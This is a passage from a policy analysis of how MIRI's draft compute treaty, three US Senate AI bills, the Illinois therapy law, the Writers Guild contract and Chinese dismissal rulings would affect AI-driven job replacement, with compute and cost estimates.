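By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the number above 10^25 FLOP at about 30. The draft does not require anyone to delete these models. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and Scher and colleagues conclude that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them", though they think governments could still prevent large modifications.

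Closed models could also stay in service. The commentary on the draft describes running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of AI chips. Inspectors would check that data centres were doing this and not secretly training new models. One safeguard is to connect the chips with slower cables, because training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), one of the draft's authors, would also allow inference on existing systems that aren't catastrophically dangerous. Barnett thinks that as companies and the public come to depend on AI, taking away tools they already use would make a halt more expensive and less popular. But allowing continued use would also let employers keep the models they already use to replace workers.

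Some of them would have to change where they run those models. The memory limit for an unmonitored group of chips is 1,280 gigabytes, and Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,600. A law firm with its own Kimi K3 server would have to move the server to a monitored site and connect to it remotely, unless it compressed the model further. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is much smaller and could still run in the office.

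Employers in countries outside the treaty would be worse off, because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips. They could still rent computing from member countries. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also block them from renting computing or using models through APIs.

A halt could even increase the supply of AI labour at first. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder rule that limits the share of its compute a company can use to develop new abilities. They estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. In their illustration, a company cuts the share used to develop new abilities from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%, which gives customers 2.7 times as much compute.

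MIRI's treaty could free more chips than that, since frontier developers could no longer use them for large training runs. If the company in the illustration gave customers its whole 64%, they would have more than four times as much compute as before. The price of AI work might then fall, and employers would have more reason to use existing models for tasks they can already do.

But other parts of the draft would limit the computing power available to run models. Inspectors could order chips switched off if they couldn't verify what the chips were doing. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips, and the United States and China could agree to limit how many chips manufacturers produce. The cost of running a model might therefore fall soon after the halt, but much more slowly after that.

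The draft allows inference partly because, in August 2025, MIRI thought no existing model was obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. Barnett argues that models able to automate AI research would need controls on inference too. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Governments negotiating a treaty now might decide that the strongest models are already that capable.

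Controls of this kind could protect some jobs, but only by accident. If inspectors looked for prohibited work, such as AI research, an accounting firm could still use the strongest models for its accounts. The firm might lose access to those models if data centres were allowed to run only approved models and the strongest ones failed to get approval.

### How long the cap would delay a new ability

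Suppose an ability would take 10^26 FLOP of training today. The earlier formula for the delay, written with a yearly efficiency gain instead of a halving time, is:

years = ln(need ÷ cap) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

If efficiency improves threefold a year, which is the low end of published estimates, a cap of 10^24 delays the ability by ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Delay with a cap of 10^24 | Delay with a cap of 10^25 | Delay with a cap of 10^27 |
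|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | None |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 1.0 year | None |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 7 months | None |

The 60-fold figure is the rate of catching up to abilities that some model already has. Developers working on an ability that no released model has would have no stronger model to copy, so a delay closer to four years than to one seems more realistic. The delay could be even longer if better algorithms help small training runs less than large ones, as Gundlach and Fogelson's team found.

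However, developers could post-train an old frontier model or let it reason for longer, which would produce some new abilities sooner than training a model from scratch.

It also matters when the treaty takes effect. When MIRI explained its thresholds, it imagined the treaty taking effect in one to two years. Before then, a company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and release it. The treaty would then treat it as an existing model, so employers could keep using it.

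The calculation also assumes that both the United States and China take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That could delay new abilities in China, but it wouldn't stop Chinese companies from catching up with American models that had already been released.

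### What the research limits would add

The draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, so that the cap stays effective for longer. Governments would have to monitor or ban work on training methods that greatly improved general-purpose models or greatly reduced the compute they required. The list of approved techniques would apply to every training run above 10^22 FLOP and would cover methods of selecting and generating data as well as model designs. Covering data is important because better data seems to account for much of the recent progress.

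The effect on the delay is easy to calculate. Halving the pace of progress doubles the delay. If efficiency would normally improve threefold a year, half that pace means about 1.7-fold, since 1.7 × 1.7 is roughly 3:

| Pace of efficiency gains | Delay if the normal gain is 3-fold a year | Delay if the normal gain is 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| Half | 8.4 years | 2.2 years |
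| A quarter | 16.8 years | 4.5 years |
| None | No end | No end |

Without restrictions on research, the limit on unmonitored chips would soon be too high as well. If the compute needed for training fell by two-thirds every year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable. Barnett thinks some research restrictions would probably be necessary for any restraint to last more than a few months.

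Estimates of how much the restrictions would slow progress are largely guesswork. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But a single discovery can equal years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required about sevenfold, which equals almost two years of progress at a threefold gain per year. Monitoring researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

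Koopmanschap, Barten and Barnett warn that enforcement would become harder as training required less compute, because developers could hide smaller groups of chips or split a training run across several sites.

Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a conference version of the draft in July. They still believed the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

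The draft's research rules permit and encourage research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. A company could therefore keep studying how to automate insurance claims, and researchers who could no longer work on general models might move into similar projects.

### The room left for specialised systems

The post-training limit determines how far a company could adapt an existing model to one kind of work. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, it allows this much text:

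10^23 ÷ (6 × 37 billion) = about 450 billion tokens

That is only 3% of the text DeepSeek originally used to train the model, but it is a lot for a specialised system. If customer support conversations are 2,000 tokens long, a company could train the model on about 225 million of them.

Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance faster, because the model also has to generate the answers it trains on. If inspectors counted the computation used to generate them, each token would take about eight operations per active parameter instead of six, and the limit would fall to about 340 billion tokens. Within that limit, a programming agent that used 100,000 tokens per attempt could make about 3.4 million attempts.

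The draft's other articles restrict companies more than the calculation suggests. Post-training above 10^22 FLOP, or 45 billion tokens for this model, would need approval from both countries' inspectors, who could refuse or demand changes. The company could use only approved techniques and would have to show the technical body its training data, which might include customers' private messages. But the definitions leave unclear whether several runs on the same model would count together. If they didn't, a company could adapt a model in stages, using well over 450 billion tokens in total.

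Some of the training runs from earlier cases show where the limits would fall:

| Training run | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training Kimi K2 on 34 billion tokens of copied answers | 6.5 × 10^21 | Allowed without permission |
| Google's translation system of 2016 | 7 × 10^21 | Allowed without permission |
| Thomson Reuters' final run for its larger model | 3 × 10^23 | Forbidden without an exception |
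| Cursor's own training for Composer 2 | 1.7 × 10^25 | Forbidden without an exception |

Thomson Reuters would have had to cut its training run by about two-thirds. The estimate for that run is rough, but it suggests that the treaty would affect some companies that adapt models for professional work, as well as those that build general ones. Cursor's training used about 170 times the limit, so the company would have had to find a different approach.

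The treaty would still allow distillation on a useful scale. A company could train a small model on an existing frontier model's answers without asking permission if the training used less than 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to train a model with 3 billion active parameters on more than 500 billion tokens. The treaty could therefore stop the strongest models from improving while companies kept training cheaper models to do the same work.

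### Support, translation and programming under the treaty

The treaty would have little effect on customer support. Intercom's Fin could keep answering customers with its present models, and Intercom could make small improvements to them without permission. Businesses that haven't yet automated their answers to easy questions could still do so. The treaty might protect some harder work, such as complicated refunds and difficult phone calls, if existing models couldn't do it well enough even with better software around them.

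Translators would gain even less. Anyone could train another system the size of Google's from 2016 without a permit, and the general models that later took over some creative translation would still be available. Progress on languages with little written text may depend on stronger general models, but the post-training limit would probably not constrain a developer trying to adapt an existing model to such a language, because the text would run out long before the developer reached the limit.

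Programming is where the treaty would differ most from a cap on only the largest runs. Under a cap of 10^26, open-weight developers could keep improving their models until they matched today's best closed ones. Under MIRI's draft, they would have to stop almost at once, because all their recent models with known training compute used more than 10^24. Projects of one to three days would therefore still require the strongest closed models. These might become cheaper, but employers would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

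Projects that take several weeks would be the best protected, since no released model can do them reliably. How long that lasted would depend mainly on the research limits. Developers could still give existing models better instructions, tools and tests, because this doesn't change a model's parameters or count as training. MIRI's draft anticipates that new ways of prompting could make an old model much better at some tasks, and it asks the technical body to watch for this. The body could respond by lowering the training thresholds, but employers who already had the improved software could keep it.

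## Three US bills on data centres and advanced AI

MIRI's draft treaty would let existing models keep running and could even free chips to run them. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a bill that would do almost the opposite. It sets no limit on training but would stop companies from building the large data centres where they run their models. A second Sanders bill would ban AI systems with certain dangerous traits, which might include some systems that employers already use. An older bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers to submit their largest models for government testing. None of the three bills has become law.

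| | Data centre moratorium (S. 4214) | Superintelligence ban | Testing bill (S. 2938) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 25 March 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 29 September 2025 |
| Main restriction | No building or upgrading of AI data centres | No superintelligence and no system with a listed trait; a pause on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | No release of a model above 10^26 operations unless its developer takes part in federal testing |
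| Effect on training | Indirect, through a shortage of chips | Stops development above the threshold until a new department sets rules | None |
| Effect on existing models | Limits how much work they can do | Could ban the strongest | Their developers would have to join the testing programme |
| Where job loss comes in | Preventing it is a condition for ending the moratorium | The sponsors' summary doesn't mention it | Harm to labour markets is one of the risks to study |

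### What the moratorium would stop

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. They wanted to allow time for strong federal rules, as Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Job loss is prominent in the bill's findings, which quote Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, who expected AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who predicted it could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

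A site would count as an AI data centre if it met either of these tests:

- Its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale".
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

Connected sites under common control count as one, so a company couldn't avoid coverage by dividing a campus into smaller buildings. The bill doesn't define "at scale" or set a minimum size for that test, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether a 5-megawatt building full of AI chips qualified.

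The bill would stop work on half-finished sites as well as new ones. It also forbids upgrades, another term it leaves undefined. Since its definition of a data centre includes the server racks, replacing old racks with faster ones might be illegal. Over several years, that restriction could matter as much as the ban on new buildings.

The moratorium has no end date. Congress would first have to pass laws that ensure several things:

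- The federal government approves AI products before their release.
- Workers benefit from AI's economic gains, including through policies "to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence".
- AI companies share the wealth they generate with the public.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of affected communities.

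One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The condition about jobs is vague, so a future Congress might settle for a retraining programme or insist on a ban on AI layoffs. Until those laws pass, the bill would not stop an employer from replacing its translators with a model already running in an existing data centre. But the moratorium would give AI companies that wanted to build again a strong reason to accept laws protecting jobs, whereas a training cap that ends with a safety test would not.

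To stop companies from building abroad instead, the bill would ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale. The ban would apply to all countries without comparable laws, which today probably means every country.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, told the Washington Examiner that a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs and raise costs for families and small businesses (*Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*).

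### How much work a data centre can do

A training cap limits what the best model can do, while the supply of chips limits how many tasks models can do at once and so affects the price of each task. If AI can do the work of ten million accountants but companies have only enough chips to replace one million, the other nine million have some protection while the shortage lasts.

The bill's 20-megawatt test gives a convenient unit for estimating this. Assume that each Nvidia B200 chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. A 20-megawatt site then holds 10,000 chips. At 40% of its peak speed, which is reasonable for training, a B200 does about 9 × 10^14 operations a second. Chips are less efficient when they run a model because they spend more time waiting for data from memory, so assume a quarter of that speed. Kimi K3 takes about 2 × 10^11 operations per token,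 which gives roughly 1,000 tokens a second from each chip:

10,000 chips × 1,000 tokens × 86,400 seconds = about 860 billion tokens a day

The number of workers this could replace depends on how many tokens it takes to do an hour of a person's work. Summarising a long contract may take 10,000 tokens, while an agent that repeatedly reads and tests a large program may need millions. The table assumes an eight-hour working day and a site that is always busy. The lower price is what Cursor charged for text generated by Composer 2.

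| Tokens for an hour's work | People whose work the site could do | Cost of that hour at $2.50 per million tokens | At $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 million | 2.5 cents | 10 cents |
| 100,000 | 1.1 million | 25 cents | $1 |
| 1 million | 110,000 | $2.50 | $10 |
| 10 million | 11,000 | $25 | $100 |

These figures could easily be off by several times. They can be checked against Fireworks, which was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for its customers by August. At the rate above, it would have needed about 46 such sites, or more than 900 megawatts. That seems far too much for a company that specialises in hosting open models, so the estimated rate is probably too low. Many of Fireworks' tokens must come from smaller models, and a host can process input tokens much faster than output tokens.

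Even so, the estimate shows which work a shortage could protect. A few large sites could handle most routine correspondence and translation, but replacing a million people at work that uses ten million tokens an hour would require about 90 sites, or 1.8 gigawatts.

The effect on prices depends on how fast capacity would otherwise have grown and how much customers cut back when prices rise. Suppose capacity would have doubled in a year, but the moratorium kept it flat. If demand falls by 1% for each 1% rise in price, the price would be twice what it would have been without the moratorium. If customers are half as sensitive to price, it would be four times as high, as in a rise from $2.50 to $10 in the table. A worker who costs $40 an hour would then be cheaper than the model only for tasks in the bottom row.

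The moratorium would be a poor substitute for a training cap. The same 20-megawatt site could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in about 13 days and one with 10^26 in a little over four months:

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 9 × 10^14) = 1.1 × 10^7 seconds, or 129 days

Companies already have sites larger than that. In a shortage, they would have to choose between training new models and serving customers, and some would choose training.

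### Ways around a shortage

Companies could serve many more customers from existing data centres by diverting compute from the development of new abilities. The company in Larsen and Dean's illustration could serve more than four times as many if it diverted all of that compute. That would make up for two years of lost growth if capacity would otherwise have doubled annually. A training cap combined with a moratorium could therefore make the shortage of inference less severe than a moratorium alone, since companies would have less use for those chips in training.

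Better models would stretch the same chips further. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's base model, for instance, matches V4-Pro's with about a third of the arithmetic per token. If efficiency tripled every year, a fixed set of chips could do ten times as much work after 2.1 years:

ln(10) ÷ ln(3) = 2.1

Customers may want more than ten times as much by then, particularly if agents keep taking on longer tasks. But a two- or three-year moratorium would slow, not stop, the growth of AI labour.

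Some work doesn't need a data centre, because a single gaming graphics card can run a fairly strong model. The bill doesn't restrict sales of these cards in the United States, so a translation agency or small accounting firm could put one in an office computer. This would suit routine work better than week-long programming projects, which need the largest models and a great many tokens.

Employers could also send work to AI in foreign data centres. The bill doesn't forbid Americans from using them, and a question and its answer take only a fraction of a second to cross an ocean. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) cites the journalist Casey Newton's warning that AI companies can move data centres to other states or countries, "or even into space". State and local bans are the easiest to avoid this way. The export ban in Sanders's bill would make moving abroad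 much harder, because new foreign centres would have trouble getting American chips. But chips already abroad could still be used, and Zhipu has shown with GLM-5 that a strong model can run on Chinese chips.

The moratorium would therefore be most effective at slowing expensive automation that uses many tokens, and only if it included the export ban. It would do little to slow the automation of customer support, because easy questions take few tokens to answer and companies can already handle them with existing data centres.

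The bill would at least produce some useful data. The Energy Department would have to publish quarterly reports on each centre's power and water use, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and jobs. The reports wouldn't have to include the number of chips or how much AI work the chips do, but researchers could estimate both from the power figures.

### The superintelligence ban

Sanders proposed his second bill with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the development of other advanced systems, and ban any system with a trait that could lead to superintelligence.

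The scope of the permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of their plan, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Released models may already meet the first part of that definition, judging by GPT-5.4's results on the professional assignments in GDPval. But Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill itself requires a system to beat humans in most domains or tasks. A model that cannot finish long projects would probably not meet this stricter standard.

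The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the same threshold the EU uses. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The bill would also require developers to submit plans before starting work on a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

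This part resembles a training cap, but it would end without any test of its effect on jobs. It would delay new abilities for roughly as long as the department took to get set up and approve the first models. Because the threshold is fairly low, it could apply to companies such as Cursor that adapt existing models, as well as those that build their own.

The bill's list of banned traits could have much larger effects. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, counts six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" in the bill. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include getting past restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Schlangen says the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system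 that displayed even one of them, whether inside a company or for the public. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and mentioned the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. Schlangen argues that it would still outlaw the leading companies' current models, because the sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They can both be right, because a program that looks for tumours in scans would have none of the six traits, while the models behind the most capable office and programming agents might have several. It would be hard to deny that OpenAI's models have the first trait, given the company's own figures on the share of its research that agents can complete.

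### Could the ban reach models people have already downloaded?

A training cap leaves every copy of Kimi K3 legal. On paper, a ban on possession could cover existing copies, because it applies to anyone who keeps a copy of a prohibited system, whenever they got it. The wording Schlangen describes goes considerably further than the sponsors' summary, which mentions only developing and deploying superintelligence.

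A law firm might run GLM-5.3 on its own server to summarise contracts. Epoch AI found that the same model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, which seems very close to the hacking trait. The ban depends on what a system can do, not on how its owner uses it, so it could apply even though the firm only summarises contracts. The firm's lawyers could reply that their "system" is the whole product, which only reads contracts and has never displayed the trait. Whether a court accepted that argument would determine whether the ban covered a lot of workplace software.

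The trait about deceiving people is even harder to limit in scope, because almost any language model can write a convincing lie when asked. A narrow reading would cover only models that mislead their users without being asked to, while a broad one could cover the small models on people's laptops.

Officials could not find every copy, but employers are much easier to police than hobbyists because they keep records, buy from known suppliers and have staff who might report them. Schlangen also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so few large companies would risk keeping a model that might be illegal.

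API customers would lose access too, even though they don't possess the model, because their provider does and could no longer run a prohibited system for them. This is the only restriction in the three bills that could stop AI from doing tasks it already does.

The number of workers who would benefit depends on which models remained legal. An employer who had to give up GLM-5.3 could go back to an older or more specialised system without the banned traits. Such a system would be good enough for most translation, and the customer-service agent Fin used a model from 2024 to resolve about half of its conversations with customers. The loss would hurt employers most in programming, because the ability to find and fix faults in large programs is closely related to the ability to attack them. Some programmers might get back work that had gone to AI agents, unless their employers moved it to a country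 where the models were legal.

### The testing bill

The oldest and mildest of the three bills is Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Those who refused could not release their models and would pay at least $1 million a day.

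The bill contains no standard that a model must pass, although Reason (2025) described the programme as testing and approval before deployment. A developer that had cooperated could still release a model that did badly. The department would write a report on the risks, recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days, and close the programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The "and" might mean that a model would have to damage all three to qualify. The department would also have to evaluate whether tested systems could threaten competition in labour markets, and suggest how the government could respond.

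That would be hard to learn from tests on a model. Testers can find out whether a model can reconcile accounts, but not how many accountants will lose work as a result, which depends on prices, employers and the software around the model. The threshold is also too high for this purpose. Kimi K3 almost certainly falls below it, as do the systems that took over much of translation and customer support. The bill could still give Congress earlier warning of abilities that released models don't yet have.

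LegisLetter, an unofficial tracker, lists no action on S. 2938 after its referral to committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Sen. Blackburn's office has published a broader proposal that includes an Energy Department programme with the same name as the one in S. 2938.

### Support, opposition and the November elections

According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the superintelligence ban, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Both spoke about the dangers of superintelligence, not about jobs. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on similar risks, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Other critics objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

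A broader coalition opposes data centres. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, are on the same side of the issue. The bill's requirements for union jobs and prevailing wages might win over some of the building trades unions that have fought moratoriums, but their members would get that work only once construction was allowed to start again.

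Voters have acted faster than Congress. In November, they decided 40 of 41 local data centre measures across ten states against the industry, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data centre capacity.

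If capacity would otherwise have doubled, losing 45% of the growth would leave it about 22% lower than planned. On the same assumptions as before, AI work would cost between 29% and 66% more. That is too little to save many jobs, and companies could recover much of the lost capacity by building in states that still welcome them. Analysts still expect heavy spending on AI in 2027, according to *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026).

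The Democrats' victory makes some federal law more likely, but it doesn't make any of these three bills likely to pass as written. All three will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

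Trump seems likely to veto anything like Sanders's bills. In September, he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Newsroom America reports that Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that regulates frontier models, and thinks Trump might sign it.

Casar has already suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Casar hopes some Republicans would support it. Such a law would affect employment mainly by delaying new AI abilities. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models have been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. If a ban removed all of that acceleration, an ability nine months away would take about eighteen months. Companies could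 still sell the models they had already released, with all their current abilities.

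## Rules on using AI for a job instead of rules on training it

Sanders and Casar's bill would take AI out of some workplaces by making certain models illegal to own or run. A government, union or court can instead restrict the work people give to models. Such a rule can cover both a copy of Kimi K3 on an employer's own server and the newest model from OpenAI. Illinois has one for therapy, American screenwriters have one in their union contract, and Chinese courts have developed one for dismissals.

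### Illinois bans AI therapists

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy to the public in the state, including through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may not let AI do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
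- talk or write to clients as a therapist would
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

Therapists can still use AI to book appointments, process insurance claims and keep notes. Before a therapist uses it for notes or similar support in a recorded or transcribed session, the client must get a written explanation and agree. The therapist stays fully responsible for whatever the AI produces.

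The law's stated purpose is to protect clients, but it also reserves part of a job for people. It does not guarantee how many people will have that job. Suppose a therapist spends 25 hours a week with clients and 15 on paperwork, and AI cuts the paperwork by 10 hours. A therapist who spends those 10 hours with clients can see 40% more of them, so a clinic with the same number of clients would need 29% fewer therapists. Where people are waiting for treatment, the clinic might see more clients instead of employing fewer therapists.

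The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the law. It can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. The act doesn't specify whether a violation is one conversation or a whole service. The maximum fine for an app that held 500 illegal conversations could therefore be $10,000 or $5 million.

The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with such bans, while others were making no changes until the law became clearer. This shows that the bans reduced the supply of AI therapy, but not that anyone went to a human therapist instead.

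The act doesn't distinguish between models by size, training compute or developer. A clinic that let clients talk to a therapy chatbot would break the law whether it rented the model or ran an open-weight one on its own server. But a person who downloads the open-weight model and talks to it about depression at home isn't offering therapy to the public. The act also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so general chatbots may be able to stay available.

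### The screenwriters' contract

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won rules on AI after a strike of almost five months in 2023. The memorandum of agreement, WGA (2023), states that AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material". That definition determines what studios have to pay.

The memorandum gives the example of a company that hands a writer an AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The company must pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra amount due when a writer starts without assigned material. It must also disclose that AI produced the draft, and the draft cannot reduce the writer's credit. Companies agreed not to publish AI material first to evade these terms. They can't require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script, though a writer may choose to use one with the company's consent.

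The contract therefore lets studios use AI but removes much of the saving from having it write the first draft. It does not forbid a studio from filming an AI script without hiring a writer, but the studio would have no union writer to revise the script and might struggle to copyright it.

The union enforces the contract through grievances and arbitration. The AI article sets no fine, but an arbitrator can order a company to pay what it owes. The 2023 agreement also charges interest of 1.5% a month on late initial payments, so a company that made a $100,000 payment a year late would owe $18,000 in interest. These payments are a weak deterrent if the union rarely discovers violations.

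The successor contract, WGA (2026), runs until 1 May 2030 and keeps these protections. Its main addition on AI requires companies to notify the union if they are paid to license writers' work for training a commercial generative AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the union's summary "fairly light" on AI.

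The contract explicitly covers open-weight models, since its definition of generative AI names Meta's Llama alongside ChatGPT. Their use is harder to detect, because a studio that runs Llama on its own computers has no outside supplier whose records could show what it did. The union relies on companies to disclose AI material and to meet with union representatives twice a year if asked, and on writers to report what they see.

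There is little public evidence of how well this works. The union's *Know Your Rights*, updated on 13 November 2026, promises strong enforcement. For AI, it lists court briefs, letters, endorsements of bills and responses to consultations, but no arbitration. That may be because companies are obeying the rules or because violations are going unnoticed. Employment figures wouldn't settle the question because, according to the union's summary of the 2026 contract, an industry-wide contraction has reduced the number of jobs.

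### Chinese rulings on dismissal

Article 40(3) of China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss someone when a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. Three employers relied on it after replacing people with AI, and all three lost.

| City | Worker | What the employer did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Map data collector, employed since 2009 | Automated the work and abolished the department | Double the statutory severance |
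| Guangzhou | Graphic designer, employed for over three years | Abolished the post and negotiated only over severance | About 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 already paid |
| Hangzhou | Quality supervisor for an AI model | Offered a lower post with a pay cut from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month | More than 260,000 yuan |

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the reasoning in the Beijing case was that adopting AI was the employer's business decision and a risk it should have foreseen, unlike an event outside its control. Dismissing the worker shifted that risk onto the worker. Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the Hangzhou court added that the company in its case had not faced "business downsizing or operational difficulties".

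The Guangzhou designer, Wei, first lost in arbitration, as China Youth Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员* (2026) describes. Two courts then found that the company still needed designers for complex projects and had never trained Wei for that work. The judge, Chen Shiyuan, did not rule out lawful dismissals. In China National Radio's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026), Chen says courts must ask whether AI's takeover of a particular job was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. They must also ask whether the job's function has permanently disappeared, and whether training or a transfer could have kept the person employed. A stronger model could make it easier for employers to pass this test.

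Workers have to start these cases themselves, first in arbitration and then, if either side objects, in court. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) reports that the authorities designated the Hangzhou ruling a model for later cases. The worker's lawyer said people had become far more willing to sue. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports that Hangzhou's labour dispute cases rose by 62% in 2025, but that figure covers every kind of dispute and mostly predates the ruling.

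None of the three workers got the job back. They asked for money, and a company can compare that cost with what it saves:

months to recover the cost = compensation ÷ (monthly pay − monthly cost of AI)

If AI did the Hangzhou supervisor's work for almost nothing, the company would recover the 260,000 yuan in saved salary in about ten months. Ordinary severance would have cost it a substantial part of that anyway. The rulings give employers a reason to retrain people or wait, but a company that expects to save a salary for many years may decide to pay.

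Employers can also use Article 41, which allows redundancies for "major technological innovation", but only when a company cuts at least 20 people or a tenth of its workforce. The company must consult staff and report its plan to the authorities. *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (周, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says companies rarely use this route for AI because the standard is unclear, the procedure is strict and the cost is high. If courts clarified the standard, large layoffs could become easier to defend than single dismissals.

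The government went a little further on 23 October 2026, when the State Council's General Office asked officials to be careful about how widely and quickly labour-intensive industries adopt AI. It encouraged companies to give affected workers advance notice and help with changing jobs, and called for an assessment of employment risks when officials review certain AI projects. But 虎嗅网's *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026) points out that the document doesn't define what counts as a large effect on employment, explain how to assess one or set any penalty.

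The rulings don't depend on which model the employer uses. A company that replaces a designer with an open-weight model on its own server faces the same questions about staff training, transfers and consultation as one that pays for API access. The employer keeps the duty when it changes supplier, whereas an API provider's terms don't cover the new supplier's model.

### How employers and customers can avoid the rules

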